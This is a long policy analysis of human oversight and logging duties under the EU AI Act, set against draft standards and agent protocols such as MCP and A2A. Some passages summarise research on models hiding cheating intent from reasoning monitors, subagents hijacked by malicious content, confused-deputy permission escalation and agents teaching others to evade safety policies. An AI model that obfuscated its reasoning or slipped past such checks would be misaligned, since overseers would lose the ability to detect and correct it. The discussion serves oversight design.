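Article 14 of the AI Act leaves companies more freedom than many people assume. Suppose the recruitment agent, which must comply with it, sorts 400 applications for a warehouse job, invites 20 people to interview and rejects the rest.

Paragraph 1 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. It does not specify when a person must step in. A hiring manager could approve each rejection, watch the agent work or respond to alerts.

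Under **paragraph 2**, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which limits how late the manager can step in. If the agent wrongly rejects someone on Monday and the company fills the job on Friday, a monthly review comes too late for that person. Holding all rejections for two days would give the manager time to check them.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the way people use it. The vendor can build the measures into the product, leave them for the customer to carry out, or do both. The appropriate measures can therefore change as agents improve, without any change to the law.

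**Paragraph 4** lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

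Nothing on this list requires approval before each action. A manager who approved all 380 rejections without understanding the ranking would probably fail to meet the first and third points. Supervision by exception could fail to meet them too if the alerts didn't explain what was wrong.

The point about automation bias is easy to satisfy on paper. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) includes an example checklist item on whether overseers have learned that they tend to trust AI too much. A manager could pass that check after an hour's training and still accept every ranking. The paper also describes a more demanding approach, testing whether oversight works in the setting where people will use it.

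An automated reviewer could not meet these requirements by itself, because under Article 14 the overseers must be "natural persons", meaning humans. The reviewer could still block some actions and raise alerts, as long as a manager can monitor the agent and stop it. The less the manager sees, the harder it is to argue that the oversight is effective.

Paragraph 5, the two-person check for remote biometric identification, is much stricter. The system can run any number of searches, but two people must separately approve each match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt only where the law considers the check disproportionate.

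The second person helps less if both people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors are unrelated, only 4% of false matches will be confirmed by both. If the same lookalikes fool them both, the figure could stay close to 20%.

This paragraph of the article comes closest to the kind of lock-in people fear. If a model became much better than people at checking faces, companies would still need two human checkers until legislators changed the article. But a false match can cause serious trouble for an innocent person, so keeping a human responsible may be worth some lost efficiency.

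### What the draft standard lists

The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, could still narrow the freedom that Article 14 leaves. The contents page of CEN-CENELEC's draft lists three kinds of oversight measures: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. This suggests that the committee has considered several designs. Supervision by exception combines the last two measures. No heading mentions approval before each action, although the text itself might still require it.

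One heading is "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the committee has at least thought about systems that act too fast for a person to intervene. The heading doesn't show whether the draft allows other safeguards in such cases or tells companies not to use the system. Other headings cover the overseer's reaction time, overload, and testing for automation bias. Requiring a test for automation bias would go further than the awareness of it that Article 14 mentions.

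The draft is stricter about biometric identification, as the law requires. One heading in that part, "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", suggests that the product may have to hold back a match until people have checked it. Another heading concerns the independence of the reviewers, and the lookalikes show why that independence matters.

None of the standard's headings mention agents. Its scope statement says that it covers AI systems in general and is not specific to any sector. The same requirements may therefore have to work for both a program that scores loan applications once a day and an agent that makes thousands of tool calls.

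ISO/IEC is also developing an international document on the same subject, ISO/IEC 42105. Work began in August 2023, and the draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), went out for comment in November of that year. It covers how people can control and monitor AI systems. It would not by itself create a presumption of conformity, but the people who write company policies and purchasing rules may well copy from it.

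### Where a stricter rule could come from

Per-action approval is more likely to come from national guidance than from Article 14 or the headings of the draft standard. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), published a guide to human oversight which says that, for high-risk systems, a person should usually validate each action, "even if the volume of actions is high". The guide does not particularly recommend oversight after the fact, because some harm to people's rights is difficult to reverse.

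In the guide's two examples, a doctor confirms each dose from an insulin pump before the patient receives it, and an official confirms each welfare payment that a system proposes. Both checks make sense when there are only a few decisions. But some modern insulin pumps adjust the dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and no doctor could approve each change.

How long approval takes depends on what counts as an action. For the recruitment agent, it could mean each decision about an applicant or each tool call. At a minute per approval, a manager could review 400 decisions in less than seven hours. If the agent made 50 tool calls per applicant, approving all 20,000 would take 333 hours. The examples in the Spanish guide suggest that an action means a decision, but a cautious company might not want to rely on that.

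The guide is not binding, and AESIA plans to update it as the European standards develop. Until then, a Spanish company has good reason to follow it because it comes from the authority that supervises AI. A vendor that sells in several countries may also find it easiest to build one product that meets the strictest country's rules.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a very different view of frequent intervention. Its May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* says that a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly has a design problem and should not be used until the risks are fixed. The checklist recommends capping each overseer's workload, planting errors, and giving overseers the authority to stop the whole system without fear of punishment. For reviewing past decisions,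 it suggests sampling perhaps 10% of the logs.

The EDPS also recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects, such as disciplinary cases, but Article 14 requires this only for biometric identification. The EDPS checklist is a self-assessment tool, but it shows how guidance can extend a rule for one technology to others.

Singapore's framework for agents calls for human approval at selected points. Bengio and colleagues report that these include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. This resembles the arrangement that works best for the invoice agent, where the accountant approves the email but not every search. Companies still have to decide which actions count as high-stakes.

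Some people want a record of every action without requiring a person to approve each one. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that each important action by an agent needs a recorded decision to allow it, refuse it or send it to a person. In a reply, Remy Wehrung warned that constant checks could become a system of permanent advance approval. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defended the post, compared the idea to bank fraud detection, where software scores every payment and staff look at only a few.

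The bank comparison fits supervision by exception well, but a standard would have to distinguish clearly between recording an action and approving it. If the standard required a "decision" for every action without saying that software could make it, a company's lawyers might insist that a person make each one, to be safe.

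## What logs record and what they miss

Recording an agent's actions takes far less human time than approving them. A company can let its agent run and find out later what it did, as long as the log holds the right information. What the log needs to include depends on its purpose.

Some people want to detect trouble in time to act. In the false debt example, they would have to notice the wrong ledger entry in step 10 before the summary goes to the auditor in step 12, perhaps a minute later. Only software can read a log that fast, so the entries must be short and in a predictable format. An investigator reconstructing the incident a month later has more time but needs more detail, including the original invoice. Assigning responsibility requires facts that an agent's software may never receive, such as which company supplied the subagent and whether the accountant was supposed to check its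 work.

### What Article 12 asks for

*Article 12* requires logging throughout a high-risk system's lifetime. Its second paragraph, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, gives three purposes for the logs: to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to help the provider track the product after selling it, and to help the customer monitor it in use. The logs may also help settle who was at fault, though that is not one of the listed purposes.

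The appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Only remote biometric identification has its own short list of entries. A loan-scoring program and an agent with fifty subagents can both comply with the same two paragraphs of Article 12, so the article is unlikely to lock in a particular kind of log by itself.

The duty is loosely worded but still hard to meet. The recruitment agent might keep notes on which applicants managers hired and, over six months, gradually start to favour graduates of two universities. Each ranking would look reasonable by itself, so the change would show up only if somebody compared March's rankings with September's. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

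### What counts as an event

The European draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, defines an event very broadly, as a "change of states of any type" or a change in a particular set of circumstances. According to CEN-CENELEC's notes, events can form a causal chain, and an expected change that fails to happen is also an event.

The draft's examples are much narrower and include a temperature reading, a device switching from "on" to "off", a change in prediction accuracy, a change in security status and a drop in data quality. These would suit a system that monitors a factory boiler, but none is a plan, a tool call or a task that one agent gives to another.

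The definition almost certainly still covers those things. An agent that drops a step from its plan has changed state, and handing 31 invoices to a subagent changes the circumstances. The examples are also only things that events "can include", not a complete list. But engineers in a hurry tend to copy examples, and an auditor will find it easier to ask for a missing accuracy figure than for a missing record of delegation. Two vendors could both follow the draft and produce very different logs, only one of which would help explain the false debt.

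The draft adopts the three purposes in Article 12 and adds a fourth for biometric systems. It requires the provider to decide how much traceability the system needs, based on its intended purpose and the harm it could do. One test is whether that harm would be irreversible, in which case the provider must keep the logs until people can identify and attribute it. An unfairly rejected applicant might not find out for two years, so this rule could require companies to store logs for much longer than they would choose to.

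Traceability here requires only that the logs give "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The invoice agent would pass both checks on the day of the false debt, because it was the right version and was reconciling invoices.

A clause titled "Continual reassessment of events to log" suggests that the committee expects providers to revisit their choice of events. The committee's draft builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. The public draft of that standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives a good reason for reassessment: developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and what is important may change later.

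### Two sources closer to agents

ISO/IEC 24970 fits agents better than the European draft's examples do. It mentions logging decisions, communication between a system and its components, and handoffs between AI systems. It also requires logging functions to connect related events, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A vendor could use the last condition to avoid connecting events, which is the hardest part of logging. Smith reports that the standard reached its final draft in spring 2026.

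The information it requires is less useful in the invoice case. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, lists error codes, severity levels, failed operations, retries and escalations. The false debt would produce none of these, because every tool call worked.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes standard names for the records that programs produce about their own work. A record of one operation, called a span, has a start, an end and a link to the operation that started it, so software can display an agent's work as a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes names for creating an agent, calling an agent and running a tool.

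These conventions also help when a job moves from one company's software to another's. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains that an agent and an outside tool used to produce two unconnected records of the same job. The conventions now let both sides share an identifier that joins the records. Greptime sells a database for storing such data, but it acknowledges that the conventions are unsettled.

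The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are still at the "Development" stage. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, on the blog of the software company TrueFoundry. A regulation that specified their field names now would lock in names that the designers have not finalized.

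### A log of the false debt

Here is an invented log of the invoice job, shortened to the entries that matter:

| Time | Part | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:09 | Main agent | Subagent called | 31 PDF files |
| 09:01:44 | Subagent | Result returned | Invoice 417: €18,400 |
| 09:02:10 | Main agent | Compared with orders | Invoice 417: no fixed price, no mismatch |
| 09:04:31 | Main agent | Compared with payments | Invoice 417: €1,840 paid, €16,560 open |
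| 09:04:50 | Main agent | Emails searched | 3 messages opened |
| 09:05:12 | Main agent | Ledger entry written | Debt of €16,560, success |
| 09:06:03 | Main agent | Email sent | Summary to auditor, success |

This log is fairly good, because an investigator can follow the wrong amount back to 09:01:44 and then open the PDF, if the company kept it. OpenTelemetry's default settings would produce a much worse log, because its conventions leave out message contents unless someone turns them on, and include tool inputs and results only where privacy policies permit. The investigator would see which model ran, how long it took and which tools it called, but might not find any amounts in euros.

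That default is sensible because messages to an agent can contain bank details or medical records. Greptime reports that the conventions recommend keeping the full content in separate storage, with its own access rules, and putting only a reference in the log.

Even with the amounts included, the log leaves three important questions open.

Suppose the agent originally planned to send any mismatch above €5,000 to the accountant, but at 09:05 it wrote the correction itself. Under the European draft, the missing request to the accountant counts as an event because someone expected it and it didn't happen. But software can record a missing step only if it has a copy of the plan to compare with. OpenTelemetry has since added a planning operation, so a log can show that the agent made a new plan and how long that took, but not why the plan changed. Wang points out that spans do not expose a model's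 private reasoning.

**Which earlier data shaped the action?** The log lists events in order, and a tree of spans shows which operation started which, but neither shows that the agent wrote the ledger entry because of something in the second email. A company can trace files fairly well, by recording that a report contains rows from a certain spreadsheet. Tracing influence inside a model is much harder because the model takes in the whole conversation at once. A complete record of the inputs only narrows down what could have influenced the action.

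An investigator could test this by running the step again without one of the inputs and checking whether the action changes. A model can respond differently each time, so one run isn't enough. Testing each of the 34 inputs (31 invoices and 3 emails) with 20 runs would take 680 runs. If the action depended on two inputs together, the investigator would have to test 561 pairs, which would take 11,220 runs. Software could do that for an important case, but a job with thousands of inputs would need a more efficient method. The investigator also needs the exact version of the model, which its maker may have withdrawn.

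A log does not by itself show whether the agent's account matches the real world. "Success" at 09:05:12 means that the ledger accepted the entry, but it doesn't establish that the company owes the money. If the agent also writes "all corrections checked" in its summary, the log records that sentence whether or not it is true.

Records from other systems help with part of this problem. ISO/IEC 24970 allows logs to come from outside observers and other systems, so a company could check the mail server's records to see whether an email the agent claimed to have sent actually went out. But comparing records wouldn't reveal the false debt, because the ledger and the agent's record both contain €16,560. Only the original invoice or a statement from the supplier would show that the figure was wrong.

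The log also leaves out what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures come from confusion over who does what, poor delegation, or oversight that nobody actually carried out. For the invoice job, a fuller log would record whether the accountant opened the correction, what was on the screen and what they changed. Employees may reasonably object, because a log that times each of their decisions can also be used to monitor them.

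### Written reasoning as a record

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and that text is the most obvious place to look for why a plan changed. It can be very useful, but it does not reliably record everything that influenced the model.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, then examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in 25% of these cases on average, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. An investigator who relied on the reasoning alone would usually have missed the hint's influence.

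The hints in that study were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR used more complicated hints that the models had to work through in writing, and their use of the hints was almost always visible in that writing. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that automated monitors generally detected misbehaviour much better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final answers. Longer reasoning tended to help.

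So written reasoning seems most informative when the model needs it to complete the task. For the false debt, the reasoning before the ledger entry might well include a line like "no explanation found, recording the difference as owed", which would be worth keeping. The subagent probably would not mention the misreading in its reasoning, because it took €18,400 to be the number on the page. All these results come from 2025 models, and newer ones may be better or worse.

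A standard that depended on written reasoning could restrict how companies build models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, warns that future models may do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of text. If a standard required readable reasoning, a company might be unable to sell such a model for high-risk uses, even if it made fewer mistakes than models that reason in text. Some people would welcome that restriction, because readable reasoning is a valuable safeguard that competition could otherwise remove. But then legislators should debate it openly as a limit on model design, instead of letting it take effect through a field in a logging format.

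The requirement could also make the logs less useful to investigators. If auditors mark companies down for worrying statements in the reasoning, companies have a reason to train their models not to make them, which may not stop the misbehaviour itself. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI report that when they penalised a model during training for reasoning that showed an intention to cheat, it went on cheating, but its reasoning often no longer showed that intention.

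Under a safer rule, companies would keep written reasoning where it exists and base their findings on actions, inputs and outside records. An auditor could then use the reasoning as a lead, since it is often but not always accurate.

### What makes a log hard to change

Log formats have network effects, unlike approval buttons. Each program that can read a format makes it more useful to companies whose logs use it, so *s* in Arthur's model is well above zero. Greptime cites a survey by the software company Elastic in which 89% of organisations using OpenTelemetry in production rated vendors' compliance with it as critical or very important.

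Changing a log format can break saved searches without causing an error. Version 1.37 of the conventions renamed the field that identifies the model's provider and replaced the separate event for each message with three fields that hold the whole exchange. An auditor who ran a saved search for the old field name on a new log would get no results and might conclude that nothing had happened.

OpenTelemetry tells existing tools to keep producing the old version of the format by default and lets users turn on the latest one. This keeps the auditor's search working, but companies that never look at the setting may stay on the old format for years.

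Storage can also tie a company to an early choice, especially if it logs everything the model sees. A model usually receives the conversation so far each time it runs, so a log that saves every input in full keeps storing the same text. If each step adds one page, the total after *n* steps is:

**pages stored = n × (n + 1)/2**

If every log entry includes a full copy of the input, the twelve-step invoice job produces 78 pages. A job of 384 steps, 32 times as long, produces 73,920 pages, almost 950 times as many. If the company instead stores each page once and refers back to it, the log grows only 32-fold. A rule that required full copies would take little storage for today's short jobs but waste a great deal on long ones.

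Audit tools and evidence formats make switching harder. An auditor may have software that checks one format, and a regulator may have learned to trust that format. A company that changes formats must still be able to read its old logs for as long as it has to keep them.

Other features make change easier. The ISO/IEC draft requires no fixed structure for the logging software, and its data format is only an example. OpenTelemetry lets companies use their own name for an operation when no standard one fits. *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation* (Krishnachaitanyakc, April 2026) proposed a planning operation that needed one new value and no new fields, and by August the conventions included such an operation. Five releases in a row, from 1.37 to 1.41, changed the parts about AI, so the designers, at least, can still revise the conventions.

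### Logs compared with human roles

A single log format is more likely to dominate the market than a single role for the human overseer, because sharing a format is more useful than sharing a role. But settling on a mediocre format should do less harm than settling on a mediocre role, because a program can convert old logs by renaming the fields, while a hospital's procedures can't be converted that way.

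A logging rule also leaves more room for improvement than an approval rule. If a standard requires a poor log, a vendor can keep that log and add a better one, using some extra storage. But a company that adds supervision by exception must still have a person approve every action if a rule requires it. Mandatory written reasoning would be more like the approval rule, because a company whose model doesn't reason in text couldn't comply by adding a second log.

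Vendors may choose to record only the minimum. Extra records cost money, can expose personal data and may help the other side in a lawsuit. If auditors check only for the fields on a standard's list, a cautious lawyer could advise a vendor to record nothing else. Vendors could then leave plans and delegations out of their logs for years, even though no rule forbids recording them.

Those omissions are the hardest part of logging to repair. A better standard in 2029 could require vendors to record where each piece of data came from, but no conversion program could add that information to a log from 2028. Keeping the original inputs helps, because an investigator can use them to answer questions that nobody thought of at the time. For the invoice agent, that means keeping 31 PDFs a month, which the company probably does anyway for its tax records. For the recruitment agent, it means keeping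 the CVs of rejected applicants, and data protection law limits how long a company may do that.

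## How systems are divided, and what falls between the parts

An event log mostly records what passes between parts of a system, and people can place checks only at those same points. The accountant can block the invoice agent's email because sending it is a separate tool call. But when the subagent misreads €1,840 as €18,400, the error happens inside its model, so nobody can catch it until the subagent returns its answer.

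Whoever divides up an agent system also decides where people can oversee it. Legislators do this when they split duties between companies, and engineers do it when they split the software into agents and tools. Designers of shared protocols do it when they decide what information one company's product must send to another's.

### Who answers for what

The AI Act gives different duties to the different companies behind an agent. For the recruitment agent, the division looks roughly like this:

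| Role | In the example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company whose model the agent runs on | Document the model for those who build on it |
| System provider | The recruitment vendor | Assess the risks, build in logging and oversight, show conformity |
| Deployer | The employer that screens applicants | Assign competent overseers and monitor the agent in use |
| Tool supplier | The firm behind the calendar the agent books interviews in | Give the vendor information and help, under a written agreement |

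The tool supplier's duties are light because the Act regulates AI models and AI systems, and a calendar is neither. Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* explains that the written agreement is required only for high-risk systems and covers what the system provider needs for compliance. Suppliers that release a tool under a free and open-source licence don't have to sign one. If the calendar silently drops an interview, the applicant's complaint goes to the employer or the vendor.

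A company can also change roles without building anything. Suppose the hospital group finds that its invoice agent reads PDFs well and starts using it to rank job applications. Nannini and colleagues explain that a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The hospital group would then be responsible for a design it didn't choose, running on a model it may know very little about.

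People affected by a subagent can also be missed in everyone's assessment. The recruitment agent might pass reference checks to a subagent, which emails an applicant's former managers. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, helps companies identify the people an AI system affects. Nannini and colleagues found that it has no method for tracing those effects from an orchestrating agent to its subagents, so the former managers might not appear in the vendor's assessment. They similarly criticize the international draft on human oversight for assuming one bounded system that presents separate outputs to a reviewer.

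### Tools that arrive after the assessment

A written agreement requires the vendor to know who its suppliers are. That becomes difficult when an agent can find new tools while it is running.

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A company that wants agents to use its calendar runs an MCP server, which sends each agent a list of tools and what they do. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these lists, allows a server to change its list. Suppose the vendor assesses the recruitment agent in January, when the server offers three calendar tools. In March the server adds a tool that looks up a person's public social media posts. The agent could start using it the same day, although nobody has checked whether using it is fair to applicants.

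Under the AI Act, a change that the provider didn't foresee in its original assessment can count as a "substantial modification" and require a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent picking tools from a documented catalogue is not such a change if the provider foresaw, tested and documented that behavior. By the same reasoning, the social media tool falls outside the January assessment. Nannini and colleagues consider gradual changes harder to judge, such as an agent combining familiar tools in ways its provider never expected, because European product law developed around updates that happen on a particular day.

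A new tool at least arrives on a particular day. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving regular snapshots of the tool catalogue, along with the agent's memory and the policies that apply to it. The July 2026 revision of MCP makes this easier because a server may no longer give different tool lists to different connections, though it can still vary the list according to the user's permissions. If the lists in two snapshots taken with the same permissions differ, the vendor knows the tools have changed.

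*The EU AI Act Bends for Agentic AI* quotes Jones, who calls the Act "structurally inadequate" for agents that call third-party tools across borders. The article acknowledges the practical difficulties but argues that the law can adapt. A vendor can avoid much of the problem by blocking every tool it hasn't assessed, but its agent then loses some of the flexibility that customers pay for.

### A hundred million paths

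Could the vendor simply test everything an agent might do with its tools? If the agent can use any of *k* tools at each of *n* steps, the number of possible sequences is:

**paths = k^n**

An agent that takes 8 steps with a choice of 10 tools at each has 10^8, or 100 million, possible sequences of tool calls. Testing them all at one second each would take more than three years. Adding one tool to a server's list raises the total to 11^8, or about 214 million, which more than doubles the work.

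These figures overstate the problem. Many sequences make no sense, such as emailing a summary before writing it. Many others differ only in ways that don't matter. For example, the invoice agent can fetch purchase orders before or after delivery records. If order never mattered, there would be only 24,310 combinations of eight steps.

The number falls much further if the vendor considers only one harm. Suppose eight of the ten tools only read data, one corrects the ledger and one sends email. To find out what an email could leak, the vendor needs to know which of the eight sources the agent read before sending it, and there are at most 2^8, or 256, combinations of sources.

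Counting tools also ignores how each tool is used. An email to the auditor and an email to a stranger count as the same step, so a short list of paths can still include very different behaviour.

A boundary lets the vendor control the email without testing every path to it. Ordinary software can check each outgoing message and block unknown recipients, whatever the agent did beforehand, though it can't recognise every cumulative violation. Nannini and colleagues add that the limit has to sit outside the model. A model may ignore an instruction not to delete files, but it can't delete anything through an email connection that has no delete function.

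This works only if the vendor knows every way the agent can send data out. If a server adds a file-sharing tool, the agent can send data through it, and the email check won't cover that. New tools therefore matter mainly because one of them may bypass an existing check, and less because they multiply the paths.

### When an instruction looks like permission

Engineers also create boundaries when they let one agent delegate work to another. Anthropic describes a problem this caused for Claude Code's automated reviewer, which compares each action with what the user asked for. A subagent receives the main agent's instruction where a model normally finds the user's message, so everything in that instruction looks authorised to the reviewer.

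Suppose the accountant asks the invoice agent to reconcile the month's bills. The main agent finds duplicate invoices in the mailbox and tells a subagent to delete them, although the accountant never asked for any deletions. A reviewer that sees only the subagent's conversation finds an agent carrying out a clear request.

Anthropic's remedy is to run the reviewer at both ends of the handoff:

1. Before the subagent starts, the reviewer compares its task with what the user originally asked for. It can refuse the handoff, and in this example it should.
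2. While the subagent works, the reviewer checks its actions as it would the main agent's.
3. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer looks through everything it did, because a malicious web page or file may have taken control of it along the way. If something looks wrong, the main agent receives the results with a security warning attached.

The check at the end can only warn, so it may stop the main agent from trusting a bad result, but it can't recall an email the subagent has already sent. It also wouldn't catch the false debt, since the subagent had permission to read invoices and did nothing suspicious.

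Permissions can also fail at a handoff between agents. Nannini and colleagues describe research by Ji and colleagues on the "confused deputy", a program with broad rights that acts for someone with narrower ones. If a subagent that may only read invoices can persuade the main agent to send an email for it, the subagent has got around its limit. Ji and colleagues propose enforcing access limits on the messages between agents instead of relying on each agent's instructions.

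Dividing up the work can also make human approval less disruptive. If the accountant has to check one ledger correction, the software can hold that correction and anything that depends on it while the agent finishes the other 30 invoices. Nannini and colleagues recommend this arrangement because a reviewer who blocks the whole job will come under pressure to review less. The software must track which steps depend on which, and a mistake could let a dependent step run before the correction is approved.

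### Agents from different organisations

The company in the invoice example controls both its main agent and its subagent. It has much less control when its agent deals with a supplier's agent.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, set out a framework for these cases. They work at the Gradient Institute and wrote it for the Australian government, which published it in August. It sorts systems by the least amount of shared governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

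| Level of shared governance | An invoice example (invented) | Who can fix a problem |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | The company's agent delegates to its own subagent | The company |
| Several organisations accept common rules | The company's agent settles bills with suppliers' agents on a shared marketplace | The company for its own agent, the marketplace for the rules |
| No central authority | An unknown firm's agent emails a bill and argues about the price | The company can only protect itself, unless many organisations act together |

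Reid and colleagues examine four ordinary practices that become harder as more agents interact: finding out who caused an outcome, making sure each agent has authority to act, keeping its work visible to a person who can step in, and testing whether the system is fit for use. Some familiar methods still help, such as giving each agent only the permissions it needs and preventing any one agent from both starting and approving a payment.

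But two agents may be less independent than two employees. If both run on the same model with the same instructions, they may both misread the same invoice, and the second will approve the first one's mistake. Testing each agent separately will also miss failures that arise only when agents interact. Nannini and colleagues cite an experiment by Shapira and colleagues in which one compromised agent taught others to get around safety policies.

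Reid and colleagues spoke with companies in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside programming. Customer service systems might pass a query from one agent to a specialist, but usually in a single handoff with the full context attached, and often only one agent was active at a time. The sample was small and included several agent startups, which would be more likely than most companies to try something ambitious. The finding suggests that a committee writing a standard today for agents working across organisations would have very little experience to draw on.

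### What the protocols require

Some rules for cooperation between agents already exist, because agents can't work together unless their software agrees on a format. MCP connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to one another. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took over A2A that June. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the foundation's new Agentic AI Foundation, and A2A has since moved there too, according to the reference page *A2A Protocol*. A small group of engineers, MCP's core maintainers, accepts or rejects changes to MCP.

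MCP's wording on human consent is strong but mostly not binding. In its specification, "MUST" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that developers may depart from with good reason. The tools section says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call, and that applications should ask users to confirm operations. It also lets developers choose how users interact with tools. A product that lets an automated reviewer approve most actions can therefore still use MCP.

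The general principles in the November 2025 version of the protocol go further and require users to "explicitly consent to and understand" all data access and operations (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A message format cannot establish that users understood what they consented to, so meeting this requirement depends entirely on the companies that build the products.

The July 2026 revision did add one firm rule about people. A server may now ask the user a question only while it is handling a request from that user's software, which earlier versions only recommended. Every such question will therefore trace back to something the user or their agent started, according to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The revision also makes user approval easier to build, though it does not require it. When a tool needs to ask, for example, whether to delete three files,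 the server now returns the question and the agent's software sends the request again with the answer, so no connection has to stay open while the person thinks. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to confirm deletions with users.

A2A concentrates on identity. The A2A Protocol specification requires a server to authenticate every request, but agents obtain their credentials outside the protocol. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills and how to reach it. A company can sign its agent's card so that others can check that nobody has altered it. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that a card doesn't prove its owner has permission to do anything. A hospital's agent could confirm the identity of a supplier's billing agent without being able to confirm that anyone at the supplier authorised a new price. A2A also lets an agent pause a task to ask for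 more input, but the answer may come from another agent rather than a person.

Even identity checks are partly optional in MCP. IntuitionLabs' *MCP Server Permissions Architecture* (2026) notes that servers don't have to use the protocol's authorization system.

### Are the protocols locked in?

If network effects lock in any part of an oversight architecture today, it will probably be protocols such as MCP, because every new MCP server makes MCP more useful to every agent that supports it.

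Adoption of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has been very fast. The protocol's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so there are far fewer users than downloads, but Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads quadrupled during the year. Forkast counts more than 10,000 active public servers and cites a survey in which 41% of software organisations ran MCP in production.

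In July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) changed its core in ways that broke existing software. Until then, an agent and a server began with a handshake and kept a session open, which tied the agent to one machine. The new version removed both, so any machine can answer any request. The maintainers also marked three features for eventual removal. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) describes how advertising companies that had built on the old design have to rebuild their servers.

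The protocol's redesign is good evidence against strong lock-in, because its maintainers replaced an outdated design despite a huge user base. They eased the problem of who moves first by publishing a near-final version for testing ten weeks ahead, then releasing the final text and updated software kits on the same day. Amazon and Cloudflare supported the new version at launch. But the announcement doesn't include how many existing servers have moved, and the companies eager enough to appear in it are probably not typical.

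The change to sessions was possible because the old design created extra work every day for the companies that ran servers. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* (2026) lists this work, which included holding connections open and sending each agent back to the right machine. But if a confirmation prompt fails to protect a patient, the company running the server may never notice. The maintainers' draft for the July version left the wording of the consent principles unchanged. That isn't much evidence that the principles are stuck, since a principle that nobody enforces is easy to keep. But companies did not push to change the principles as they did with sessions.

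Future changes to MCP may be slower. Anthropic counts the July version as the protocol's fifth release, and the gaps between the last four were 84, 160 and 245 days. The maintainers have promised at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature, and they don't intend breaking changes to become normal. MCP's *Design Principles* also favors one way of solving each problem over several. That helps products work together, but it makes a poor choice more harmful.

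A2A is a weaker test because fewer companies depend on it. specification.website's *A2A Agent Cards* calls its adoption "early but accelerating". The protocol went through at least five numbered versions before 1.0 was released on 12 March 2026. Version 1.0 breaks older software because it renamed operations and changed the spelling of standard values. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documentation describes a service built on the older version 0.3.

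A market can stay locked in to one protocol for a long time while the protocol's contents keep changing. A rival to MCP would have to persuade thousands of companies to build new servers, and it would probably fail even if it were somewhat better. But MCP's maintainers can change what MCP contains, if they are willing to.

### The case for boundaries that stay put

Stable boundaries can make oversight easier to replace. If every agent reaches its tools through the same kind of request, a company can put a gateway between agents and tools that inspects each request before passing it on. The company could have a person approve emails at the gateway and later switch to an automated reviewer without rebuilding the agent or the email system. It could also change the model and keep the gateway. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that open standards let a company take its controls and records from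 one vendor to another. The foundation has an interest in this argument because it hosts MCP, but the reasoning is sound.

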